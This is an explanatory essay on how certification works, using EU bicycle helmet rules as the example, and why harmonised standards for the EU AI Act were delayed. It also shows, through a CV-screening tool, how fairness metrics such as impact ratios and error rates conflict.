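# Certification and auditing of algorithmic systems: why standards stalled, what is done instead, and what a certificate can guarantee

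## What certification is and how it works

Certification is a written statement by a body independent of the seller that a product, organisation or person meets requirements set in advance. Certifiers issue these statements for bicycle helmets, food companies' safety management and professionals' skills. In recent years, academics, regulators and companies have tried to extend certification to algorithmic systems, meaning software that scores, ranks, decides or generates, together with the data and procedures around it. They hope that people who cannot look inside such a system could use a certificate to judge whether it is fair, accurate or safe enough to rely on.

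How much a reader can learn from a certificate depends on arrangements the reader rarely sees. These arrangements are easiest to follow for a product without software, such as a bicycle helmet.

### From the committee room to the shop

Anyone who sells a bicycle helmet in the European Union has to satisfy *Regulation (EU) 2016/425* (2016), the law on personal protective equipment. The law lists essential health and safety requirements in general terms. The specific numbers are in the helmet standard, EN 1078, written by the head protection committee of CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. A standard is a published document of requirements and test methods that a recognised committee has agreed. If the European Commission requested the standard to support a law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes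 a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that whoever follows it has met the matching legal requirements, which is called the presumption of conformity. A maker may meet the law in some other way, but then somebody has to check that the other way works.

To test a bicycle helmet, a laboratory fits it to an instrumented dummy head and drops it about 1.5 metres onto a flat anvil and about 1.06 metres onto an anvil shaped like a kerbstone. Under the current standard, according to *Evaluating child helmet protection and testing standards*, the helmet fails if the peak acceleration in either drop exceeds 250 g (250 times the acceleration of gravity). CEN's *Helmets for cyclists* (2023), a draft of the next edition, specifies the procedure in enough detail to leave little room for argument. The maker supplies seven helmets for every head size. Of these, the laboratory heats one to 50 °C,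 chills two to −10 or −20 °C, ages another with moisture and ultraviolet light, and keeps one in reserve in case of doubt.

Even so, a committee can leave out a relevant test. The helmet standard EN 1078 requires only straight-on impacts, although *A Review of Cyclist Head Injury* points out that angled impacts represent real collisions better. The draft revision adds an angled impact at 6.5 metres per second and limits how fast the head may rotate afterwards. CEN plans to publish the new edition in March 2027. Until it takes effect, a helmet can pass every test in the standard without being tested for angled impacts.

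For helmets, a notified body decides what follows from laboratory measurements. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out third-party assessments under EU law. The maker applies to one notified body of its choice, declares in writing that it has not applied to another, and sends specimens along with the design file. The notified body checks the file, checks that the specimens match it, and runs the tests or has them run. Then it either issues a certificate for that type of helmet or refuses and gives its reasons. The public does not normally see the evaluation report because, apart from its duties to the authorities, the notified body may release it only if the maker agrees.

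Who monitors production after the certificate is issued depends on the risk the equipment protects against. Helmets fall in the middle category because head impacts are on neither the regulation's list of minimal risks nor its list of the gravest ones. In this category, the notified body examines the design, and only the maker monitors production. For equipment against drowning or falls from a height, a notified body also monitors production. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on each helmet. The mark inside the helmet is therefore the maker's own statement, which relies on the independent certificate for the design.

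Accreditation is official recognition by a national accreditation body that a certifier or laboratory is competent. An organisation applying to become a notified body for helmets can document its competence by other means, but the Commission and the other member states then have two months to object instead of two weeks. Outside such schemes, accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to *What is certification?* (2021) by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). IAF was one of two world associations in the field until Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over the work of both on 1 January 2026. The new organisation's recognition arrangement is meant to let a certificate from an accredited body in one country count in another.

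Public authorities are the last link in the chain, checking products already on sale. The European Commission's factsheet *Personal protective equipment* describes a joint exercise in which authorities from nine countries had a single laboratory test 70 cycling and skating helmets. Eleven failed on shock absorption. The authorities chose the helmets by agreed criteria, not necessarily at random, so the failure rate across the whole market may differ. Eleven is still a lot of failures for a type of product that nobody may legally sell without a certificate.

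Some faults arise only after the certifier has finished. In 2024 the sports retailer Decathlon recalled 13 batches of a mountain-bike helmet because a plastic part that holds the chin strap could break. The British government's *Product Recall* notice offered owners the same model from an unaffected batch, so the fault lay in particular batches and no examination of the type could have caught it. Authorities also act when few units have been sold. In 2026 Ireland's consumer authority, the CCPC, issued its *Product Safety Information Notice on a PJT bicycle helmet sold on AliExpress*, which warned of poor impact absorption in a helmet that had sold about four units in the country.

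The European Union also has procedures for cases where the rules themselves may be at fault. An authority that restricts a non-compliant helmet must report whether the problem lies in the helmet or in the harmonised standard. It can also act against a helmet that fully complies with the regulation if it finds that the helmet endangers people.

Finally, a pass does not show which of the certified products are better. *How Well Do Popular Bicycle Helmets Protect* compared 30 popular models in a laboratory. All of them had passed the impact tests in the EN 1078 standard, but the risk of injury still varied substantially between models. It varied more than twice as much for injuries from rotation, which the standard does not test, as for injuries from straight-line motion.

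### Who is checking, and what to call it

All these checks are forms of conformity assessment, which is any procedure that establishes whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write most international standards.

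Assessments are classified mainly by who does the checking. A helmet maker that drops its own helmets on an anvil is doing a first-party assessment, and so is an outside consultant who works for the maker and under its control. A bicycle-hire company that tests a sample before ordering a thousand helmets is doing a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the result. A consumer organisation also counts as second-party, since it represents users. A notified body performs a third-party assessment, because it neither supplies the helmet nor has a user's interest in it.

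The name of the final statement depends on which party makes it. A first-party statement is a declaration, and a third-party statement is a certification, unless it concerns the competence of a certifier or laboratory, in which case it is an accreditation. People use "certified" more loosely in everyday speech. Car makers sell "certified pre-owned" cars that they or their own dealers have inspected, but in the ISO/IEC vocabulary these cars come with a declaration.

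Certification is also easily confused with audits, labels, licences and warranties. An audit is an examination, and certification is a statement that may or may not follow from one. ISO/IEC define an audit as an evaluation against requirements fixed in advance, but people who audit algorithms often use the word for any systematic examination that ends in findings, whether or not it gives a pass or fail. A label is the mark or wording the buyer sees, and it may be based on a certificate, the maker's word or very little. A licence is permission that a person or firm must get from a public authority before acting. A certificate does not itself give permission, although a law can make it a condition of sale, as EU law does for helmets. It also carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own, so it is not a warranty.

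### What a certificate covers

A certificate can concern a product, the way an organisation runs its processes, or a person. People mix up the first two constantly. The best-known certificates in the world attest to ISO 9001, a management-system standard, meaning a standard for how an organisation runs its processes as opposed to how its products perform. A helmet factory with an ISO 9001 certificate has shown a certifier that it manages quality in an orderly way. Nobody need have dropped one of its helmets on anything. (ISO, for its part, certifies no one; according to ISO's *Conformity assessment* web page, applicants have to find an outside certifier.)

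Any certificate is a narrow statement about a named thing at a particular time. The helmet certificate identifies the type by number, lists the standards applied in whole or in part, and gives the issue date and an expiry date no more than five years later. If the maker changes the approved type in a way that may affect its safety, it must obtain an addition to the certificate to cover the change. The notified body must follow the state of the art and consider whether designs it has already approved would still deserve approval.

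Certifiers call the repeated checks that keep a certificate valid "surveillance", which is easy to confuse with the market surveillance that public authorities carry out. After a failed check, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

### What certification is for

A shopper can see a helmet's colour and price but may not learn how its foam behaves in a crash, even after owning it for years. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show how this kind of ignorance can lower the quality of what is on sale. Sellers know which cars are bad, the "lemons", but buyers do not, so buyers offer less to allow for the risk of getting one. Owners of good cars are then less willing to sell, the share of lemons rises, and buyers have reason to offer even less. A credible mark of quality can stop this decline by letting sellers of good cars prove that their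 cars are good and charge more for them.

A certification mark tells buyers something only if bad sellers have difficulty getting it. Letting the seller choose and pay the certifier can give the certifier a reason to be lenient. EU law partly addresses this problem by forbidding notified bodies to tie their assessors' pay to the results of assessments.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies Akerlof's reasoning to AI. Outsiders struggle to distinguish a firm that pays for safety teams and outside testing from one that merely describes itself as responsible, so the first firm cannot charge more for its effort. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% agreed that companies with stronger practices were likelier to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small,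 and the paper proposes a certification scheme, so its authors are hardly neutral about the diagnosis, but the basic observation does not depend on the survey. Publishing more information may not solve the problem, because a firm that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and anyone who might sue, while a firm that keeps quiet avoids that risk.

### A tool that screens job applicants

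Suppose a software company sells employers a tool for screening CVs. The tool compares each CV with the job advertisement, gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100 and sorts the list by score. A recruiter reads from the top and stops after finding enough people to interview. The company trained the tool on several years of old applications and the hiring decisions that followed, and now wants a certificate that the tool is fair and accurate.

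The employer who buys this tool rarely learns how the people it turned away would have done in the job, whereas the buyer of a used car eventually finds out whether the car is any good. The applicants have the most to lose from a bad tool, but they have no say in which one the employer picks.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, lay out a chain for AI much like the one for helmets: a law, a standard, an agreed test procedure, tools and metrics for carrying it out, and then certification. For the CV tool the top of the chain exists, at least in Europe. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, counts employment among its high-risk uses, though the standards meant to support it are late. Further down there is less to hold on to. Laws of this kind may call for a fairness assessment, as Agarwal and Nene observe, and still leave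 open the method, the benchmark and the tools. A certifier who took the job would have to answer at least these questions:

1. Which requirement? "Fair" could mean that men and women reach the interview list at similar rates, or that the tool misjudges both equally often. The certifier also has to settle whether the requirement applies to the scoring software alone or to the recruiter's habit of stopping partway down the list as well.
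2. Which pass mark? A helmet fails above 250 g. Somebody has to say how large a gap between groups is too large, and whether "accurate" means agreement with experienced recruiters or success in the job two years later.
3. Which evidence? The certifier could use real applications from the past, applications invented for the test, or records from employers who already use the tool. The company might supply the figures, or the certifier might insist on producing them.
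4. Who checks? The company, an employer and an outside body could all run the same test, and only the last could certify the result. It would then need someone to vouch for its competence in a field where the methods are still in dispute.
5. For how long? The certificate has to name a version of the software and a date, and somebody has to decide which changes end its validity.

Several of these questions are harder for the CV tool than for the helmet because the tool learned from data. An engineer chose the thickness of the helmet's foam, and a certifier can compare the specimen with the drawing. Nobody wrote down the rule by which the tool ranks CVs. The training process derived it from past decisions, including their prejudices, and the certifier has to infer the rule from how the tool behaves. Every copy of a program is the same, so there are no bad batches, but the same copy can work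 well for one employer and badly for the next because its results depend on who applies. A tool that treats applicants for nursing jobs in Stockholm fairly may not treat accountants in Lisbon fairly, whereas a helmet would pass the same impact test in either city. The tool can also get worse without anyone changing it, as the applicants change. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that a test before release captures a single moment, and that much of what decides the outcome, such as who uses a system, for what purpose and under whose oversight, lies outside the model that the testers examine.

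## Why agreement on standards has been slow

For about ten years, people have been proposing ways to vet algorithms before anyone relies on them. In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt called for a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which decides what medicines companies may sell. The agency would sort algorithms into classes by complexity and danger, set standards for design and performance, and keep the most dangerous ones off the market until their makers showed they were safe. Congress has not created such an agency.

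The mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded a private auditing firm, ORCAA, which offered a seal to clients that passed its audit. Her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) described the harm that scoring systems do in hiring, lending and policing. Rentlogic, a New York company that grades apartment buildings, had the seal by 2018. ORCAA went on to audit other companies' systems, but the seal never became something buyers generally look for.

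In 2018 Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, proposed a voluntary "Turing certificate" for consumer products such as phone apps and digital assistants. Independent auditors would check the product and the company behind it, and shoppers would look for the mark much as they look for Fairtrade on coffee. The Australian government published voluntary ethics principles for AI the following year, but Finkel's proposal did not lead to a certificate.

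Each of these schemes needed a standard, but none existed. O'Neil could use her own firm's judgement, which is enough to audit a client but gives outsiders little reason to trust the seal.

The IEEE, an international association of engineers that also writes the standards behind Wi-Fi, had already begun a series of standards on ethics in technology in 2016, under the project number P7000. It finished the first, on handling ethical concerns during design, in 2021. Work on P7003, the standard on bias in algorithms, began in 2017, and the IEEE published it in January 2025, almost eight years later. P7003 describes how an organisation should look for unwanted bias and document what it finds, but it sets no limit on how much bias a system may have. The maker of the CV-screening tool could follow it fully and still have to decide alone how large a gap between men and women is too large. Following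 it also brings no presumption of conformity in Europe, where only CEN, its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, and the telecommunications institute ETSI may write harmonised standards.

### From a request to a citation

A harmonised standard for AI goes through six stages, which the European Commission starts and finishes:

1. The Commission requests standards and names the legal requirements they should cover. For the AI Act it listed ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
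2. Experts write the drafts. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not write the text.
3. The national bodies open the finished draft to comments from anyone interested. This is the public enquiry.
4. The national bodies vote on the draft. If it passes, CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish it.
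5. The Commission assesses the published standard against the law and against its own request.
6. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. An authority that doubts whether a company following the standard meets the law then has to prove that it does not.

The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a citation if a member state or the European Parliament objects that the standard falls short of the law.

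The assessment has mattered more since 2016, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards are part of EU law. The court also held that the European Commission must monitor the drafting in detail and confirm that the final text complies. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it has since introduced new guidance, a new template for requests and closer oversight of drafting, partly to avoid legal challenges. It also admitted that when it relied on outside consultants for the assessment, standards commonly turned out to have faults that led to rejection or further revision. For AI it is using its own staff, and seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21 to catch such faults early.

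### Two missed deadlines and a postponed law

*AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The Act was still a proposal when the request was sent. Its final text appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, so the experts had it for only about nine months before the standards were due.

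In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope, all hard to fix at the last minute. In April, Cynthia Kroet reported for Euronews, in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, that CEN-CENELEC now expected to have the standards in 2026. In June, the Commission nevertheless updated its request with a deadline of August 2025. The drafters missed it, as they had already said they would.

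Only one of the requested standards, EN 18286, has been completed. It covers quality management, or how a company that provides AI systems organises its work. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), out for enquiry in October 2025, and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. By the end of July they had published the standard and announced, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), that "this standard changes everything". It had no legal effect until 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision citing it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later, all the other requested standards were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and it points companies to a voluntary code of practice instead.

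By then the EU had changed the law to allow for the delay. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, says that complying with the AI Act had become a heavier burden than expected because the standards were late and because member states were late in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act requires. Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports. The Council, which represents the governments, approved it on 29 June, and both institutions signed it on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for many high-risk systems were due to begin.

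Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, including the CV tool. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028.

### How much of the delay is due to AI

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and runs a public tracker of the AI standards, describes JTC 21 in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* as the largest and most inclusive committee structure anyone in the standards community has seen. He says it has hundreds of experts from 35 countries. A meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 drew about 200 people from 22 European countries, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A committee of that size that works by consensus will move slowly, which may well explain why the standards were late.

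The working group that hosted the quality-management standard also hosts the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. All three had the same convenor and rules, but only the quality-management standard is finished, so these shared conditions do not explain the difference.

The subject matter is a more likely cause of the delay. EN 18286 could build on quality-management standards such as ISO 9001, which organisations have followed for decades. ISO and IEC had also published a management-system standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, but the Commission decided that it was unsuitable because its concept of risk and its overall aims differed too much from those of the Act. So even the standard with the most precedent had to be written afresh, and it took three years and five months from request to citation.

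There is much less to copy in several of the other areas. In a separate article on the delay, Smith observes that the EU is asking for standards in areas "where there is no existing state of the art". The helmet committee can argue about whether the limit should be 250 g or lower, but everyone accepts that a laboratory can drop a helmet and measure the acceleration. No instrument can measure fairness in this way, and reasonable measures of it can conflict.

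The Commission's own criteria make agreement harder. Under its checklist, tests must be reproducible by others and wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Experts who lack an agreed method can usually still agree on a general sentence, such as "the provider shall take appropriate measures", but that does not satisfy the checklist. I expect such a committee to produce drafts whose level of detail the Commission objects to. This was one of the findings of the February 2025 review, although the published account does not specify which drafts were at fault or whether they had too much detail or too little.

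Some of the unresolved questions are also not technical. In September 2025, the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* pointed out that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights. One such choice is how many qualified women a CV-screening tool may wrongly reject for every qualified man it wrongly rejects. The legislature left this choice open, and a committee of engineers, consultants and consumer advocates has no obvious authority to make it.

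The IEEE's experience supports this explanation. Its bias standard took almost eight years and still left out the thresholds, even though the IEEE had no European law, political deadline or Commission checklist to satisfy.

But European standards can be very late for reasons that have nothing to do with machine learning. Cement has an established state of the art, yet Smith points out that the revision of its European standard, EN 197-1, has been going on for more than a decade. Radio equipment had a similar problem. The EU introduced cybersecurity requirements for connected devices before harmonised standards existed, and nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body until the standards arrived in 2025. Smith also cites medical devices and machinery. He adds that "AI is a little 'harder' than cement", which seems fair.

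The standards system can also be reasonably quick. The European Commission requested standards for digital product passports, which are electronic records of a product's materials and origin, in 2024 and cited them in 2026, about the time it had allowed for AI standards. A two-year deadline is therefore possible for a new subject, at least when the task is to agree on things like data formats rather than on what counts as harm to a person. From these cases, I think the system accounts for a year or two of the delay and the subject for much of the rest, but four or five examples are too few to establish the proportions.

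A shortage of experts probably made both problems worse. Smith lists the limited resources of the standards bodies among the causes. The EU's StandICT programme has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts to take part in standards work across all of information technology, but that is less than €8,000 each, a small part of an engineer's annual salary. The Commission also funds CEN and CENELEC to hire outside experts where skills are missing. Nobody seems to have published how many hours the drafts need or how many people can write them, so it is difficult to say how far more money would have helped.

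### Who sits on the committee

Another complaint concerns who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, told the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release the committee's minutes and working documents.

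The Commission replied that it has no official statistics on whom the members represent. The committee's online platform records only which national standards body appointed each expert. A questionnaire launched in March 2025 by the committee's own inclusiveness group found that civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This does not refute the complaint, because a consultant who works for technology companies could count as independent. That is why the campaigners want consultants to name their clients. Outsiders also cannot open the platform that holds the full results. When participants pass on what they heard in a meeting, the committee's code of conduct forbids them to reveal who else was there or whom those people work for, unless the information is in the official minutes or the people concerned agree.

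Organisations representing weaker interests take part, and some have real influence. Small Business Standards, which speaks for small firms, convenes the working group that produced EN 18286. The trade unions lead the inclusiveness group, and ANEC, the European consumer body for standards, has experts in every working group. But their budgets are modest. The Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' confederation €366,000, which has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to AI. The Commission's own evaluation found that such groups still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of attending and a lack of people who know how standards work.

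The two sides also disagreed about the law. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org, that the public interest requires the Commission to disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this applies only after a standard has been cited, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public may see the agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission also refused to adopt the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, arguing that they would exclude every company that makes AI systems, along with its technical knowledge.

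Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work. But she encouraged it to press them for more openness and suggested ways to do so, which gave the campaigners some support on secrecy.

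I don't think the evidence shows that industry's influence slowed the work down. Companies that sell high-risk systems gain from a finished standard because they then know what to do, although any that hoped the law would be postponed gained from an unfinished one. Outsiders cannot tell which motive counted for more without the minutes. There is also little sign that wide participation was the obstacle. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the only finished standard came from a group led by the small firms' representative, with ANEC involved from the beginning. The dispute over participation matters mainly for whether people outside the committee have reason to accept what it eventually agrees.

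### The fast track

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to move some of the drafting from the large working groups to a small team. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they asked JTC 21 to form the team from experts who were already active, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see each draft for information and final comments before public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the draft would skip the formal vote and be published directly. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

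CEN and CENELEC describe this as exceptional and temporary, and stress that the enquiry remains open to everyone. But when a draft skips the vote, the committee doesn't deal with comments from the enquiry until the next version of the standard. If a consumer group pointed out that a test of CV tools ignored applicants with a disability, the committee could publish the standard with that gap and start fixing it afterwards. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, but it would be refusing something it had spent more than three years asking for.

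Smith reports heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. He treats them as a real conflict between speed on one side and technical soundness and broad consensus on the other, which seems right to me. The review in February 2025 found that the standards did not fit together, and the small team may well write more coherent drafts, but it cannot supply the missing agreement about what the tests should be.

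The results so far provide little evidence about the method. EN 18286 was about to go out for enquiry when the boards made their decision, and CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that it still went through a formal vote. None of the other standards had come out by 21 October 2026, three weeks into the quarter in which they were due.

### Managing without the standards

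A provider of AI systems can meet the law without a harmonised standard, but this costs more and leaves the provider less certain of the outcome. By April 2025 the Commission had already raised the possibility of "temporary alternative solutions" in case the standards were late, and it has since clarified what these might be. It could issue guidance, which would help companies interpret the law but would not bring the presumption of conformity. It could also adopt common specifications, technical rules that the Commission lays down itself when suitable standards are missing. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

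Common specifications would bypass the committee, but Commission officials would then face the same problem that held it up. They would have to decide how to measure the fairness of a CV tool and how much unfairness to allow.

The EU eventually postponed the duties. Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give Brussels more time. She mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date does not change. But lack of time was at least one of the obstacles to agreeing on standards, so the postponement could still help.

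It may not be long enough. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft that goes out for enquiry after the beginning of December 2026 will not be cited before the duties for CV tools begin on 2 December 2027. Skipping the formal vote would shorten the process by some months, but an objection from the Commission would lengthen it again by as much. Companies also need time to apply a standard, and their assessors need time to learn it.

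For now, the maker of the CV tool can follow one cited standard and be presumed to have adequate quality management. For accuracy, data quality and human oversight, there are at most draft standards, and the maker would have to convince an authority with its own evidence that it had done enough.

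## Turning fairness and accuracy into a pass mark

Even if everyone on a standards committee agrees that the CV tool must be fair to men and women, the committee still has no test for fairness. A laboratory needs a quantity to measure and a limit for it, as it has for the helmet, but several different quantities could reasonably be called "fairness". When the groups of applicants differ, a tool that does well on one of these measures often has to do badly on another.

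### Counting who gets through

The easiest measure to calculate is the impact ratio, which needs only a head count. It is a group's selection rate, meaning the share of the group that gets through, divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If an employer receives applications from 100 men and 100 women, and the tool puts 50 of the men and 40 of the women on the interview list, the selection rate is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The women's impact ratio is therefore 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8.

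In 1978 four US federal agencies set a limit for this ratio in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, which lawyers also call disparate impact, and a rate above that level generally does not (EEOC, 2024). The 40 women selected put the ratio at exactly four-fifths, a case the wording doesn't cover. If the tool had selected 39, the ratio would be 0.78, which would generally count as evidence of adverse impact.

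The rule is looser than the helmet's 250 g limit. The agencies can object to a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, and they can overlook a larger one if there were too few applicants to rule out chance. An employer below four-fifths may also keep its procedure after validating it, which means producing evidence that it is related to the job. If another procedure would serve about as well with less adverse impact, the employer should use that one. The agencies normally start from the result of the whole hiring process, so they might ignore a CV tool with a ratio of 0.6 if later interviews closed the gap. A certifier who examines only the software can't assume that later interviews will do this.

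The ratio also changes with the cut-off, which the software company does not control. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, consider two groups whose scores have the same average, 50, but different spreads, for instance standard deviations of 6 and 14 points. If the employer interviews everyone above 50, half of each group passes and the ratio is 1. With a cut-off of 60, only 5% of the first group passes, against 24% of the second, and the ratio is 0.2. With a cut-off of 40, the first group does better, with 95% passing against 76% of the second. A recruiter working down a ranked list can therefore produce a different impact ratio for each vacancy, depending on where they stop.

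The same thing happens with real applicants. Filippi and colleagues analysed 77,460 candidates whom a recruitment company had scored with ten different models, selecting those who scored above 50. They made 20 comparisons, by gender and by ethnicity for each model. In four of them, the result under the four-fifths rule changed when the median score was used as the cut-off instead of the company's.

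### Counting mistakes

The impact ratio takes no account of whether the right people got through. To count mistakes, the certifier has to know which applicants were qualified, say in the sense that they would do the job well if hired. Four quantities then describe how the tool treats a group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group's applicants who are qualified.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects.
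- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.

Suppose that in another round of hiring 50 of the 100 men are qualified but only 20 of the 100 women, perhaps because a recruitment drive brought in many women without a licence that the job requires. The tool selects 40 of the qualified men and 16 of the qualified women, so its FNR is 0.2 for both groups. It also selects 10 unqualified men and 4 unqualified women. The PPV is then 0.8 for both groups, since 40 of the 50 selected men and 16 of the 20 selected women are qualified. But there are 50 unqualified men and 80 unqualified women, so the false positive rates are 0.20 for men and 0.05 for women, which means an unqualified man is four times as likely as an unqualified woman to get an interview.

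No adjustment of the software can remove this difference while the other figures stay as they are. Among all applicants in a group, the share who are qualified and selected is *p* × (1 − FNR), and the share who are unqualified and selected is (1 − *p*) × FPR. The PPV fixes how many unqualified people there are for each qualified one on the list, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting these together gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to show the conflict:

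FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the men this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for the women 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives. The table shows what would have to differ between the groups if the committee required some other kind of equality. In every row, the tool misses one qualified applicant in five.

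| Requirement | Selected out of 100 | Impact ratio | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, for comparison | 50 (40 qualified) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Women, with the men's PPV | 20 (16 qualified) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Women, with the men's FPR | 32 (16 qualified) | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Women, with an impact ratio of 0.8 | 40 (16 qualified) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In practice, lowering the cut-off for women would also select some of the four qualified women the tool missed. Even if it selected all four, half of the 40 women on the list would be unqualified.

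Accuracy, the share of people a tool judges correctly, does not show any of this. The tool with equal PPV judges 80 of the 100 men and 92 of the 100 women correctly. A tool that rejected every woman without reading their applications would still judge 80 of the women correctly, and it would pass a standard that required 80% accuracy for each group.

### Why better software does not help

Chouldechova's identity explains how both sides were right about the numbers in a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Among 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of the black defendants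 and 39% of the white ones reoffended. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ this much, equal PPV makes some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

For scores like the CV tool's, the conflict arises before anyone has chosen a cut-off. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated, so that about 70% of the men who score 70 are qualified, and about 70% of the women. The second is that qualified men and qualified women have the same average score, and the third is that unqualified men and unqualified women do too. They proved that all three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the same share of men and women are qualified.

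If scores are calibrated, each group's average score must match its base rate, which here is 50 for the men and 20 for the women. If qualified applicants of both sexes average 80, unqualified men must average 20 to bring the men's overall average to 50, while unqualified women must average 5 to bring the women's to 20. Men and women can have the same averages only if qualified applicants average exactly 100 and unqualified applicants exactly 0. This is true however the scores are produced, including by a human recruiter.

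A committee therefore has to decide whose complaint counts for more. Equal PPV means a recruiter can trust the list equally for men and women, but unqualified men get chances that unqualified women do not. Equal error rates treat applicants of the same ability alike, but half of the women on the list would be unqualified, against a fifth of the men. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that decision-makers who know the same score means different things for two groups have a clear incentive to treat the groups differently. They do not recommend which condition to give up. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", so the committee cannot get the answer from the data.

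### Context, tolerance and disclosure

One reply is that the setting usually makes clear which quantity matters. In Chouldechova's view, equal selection rates suit employment and university admissions, where it may be desirable or legally necessary to admit groups in equal proportion, but are hard to justify when predicting crime. The harm from errors also depends on the setting. A false positive can lengthen a defendant's sentence. In hiring, it gives someone an interview, and the person with a grievance is the qualified applicant who was turned away.

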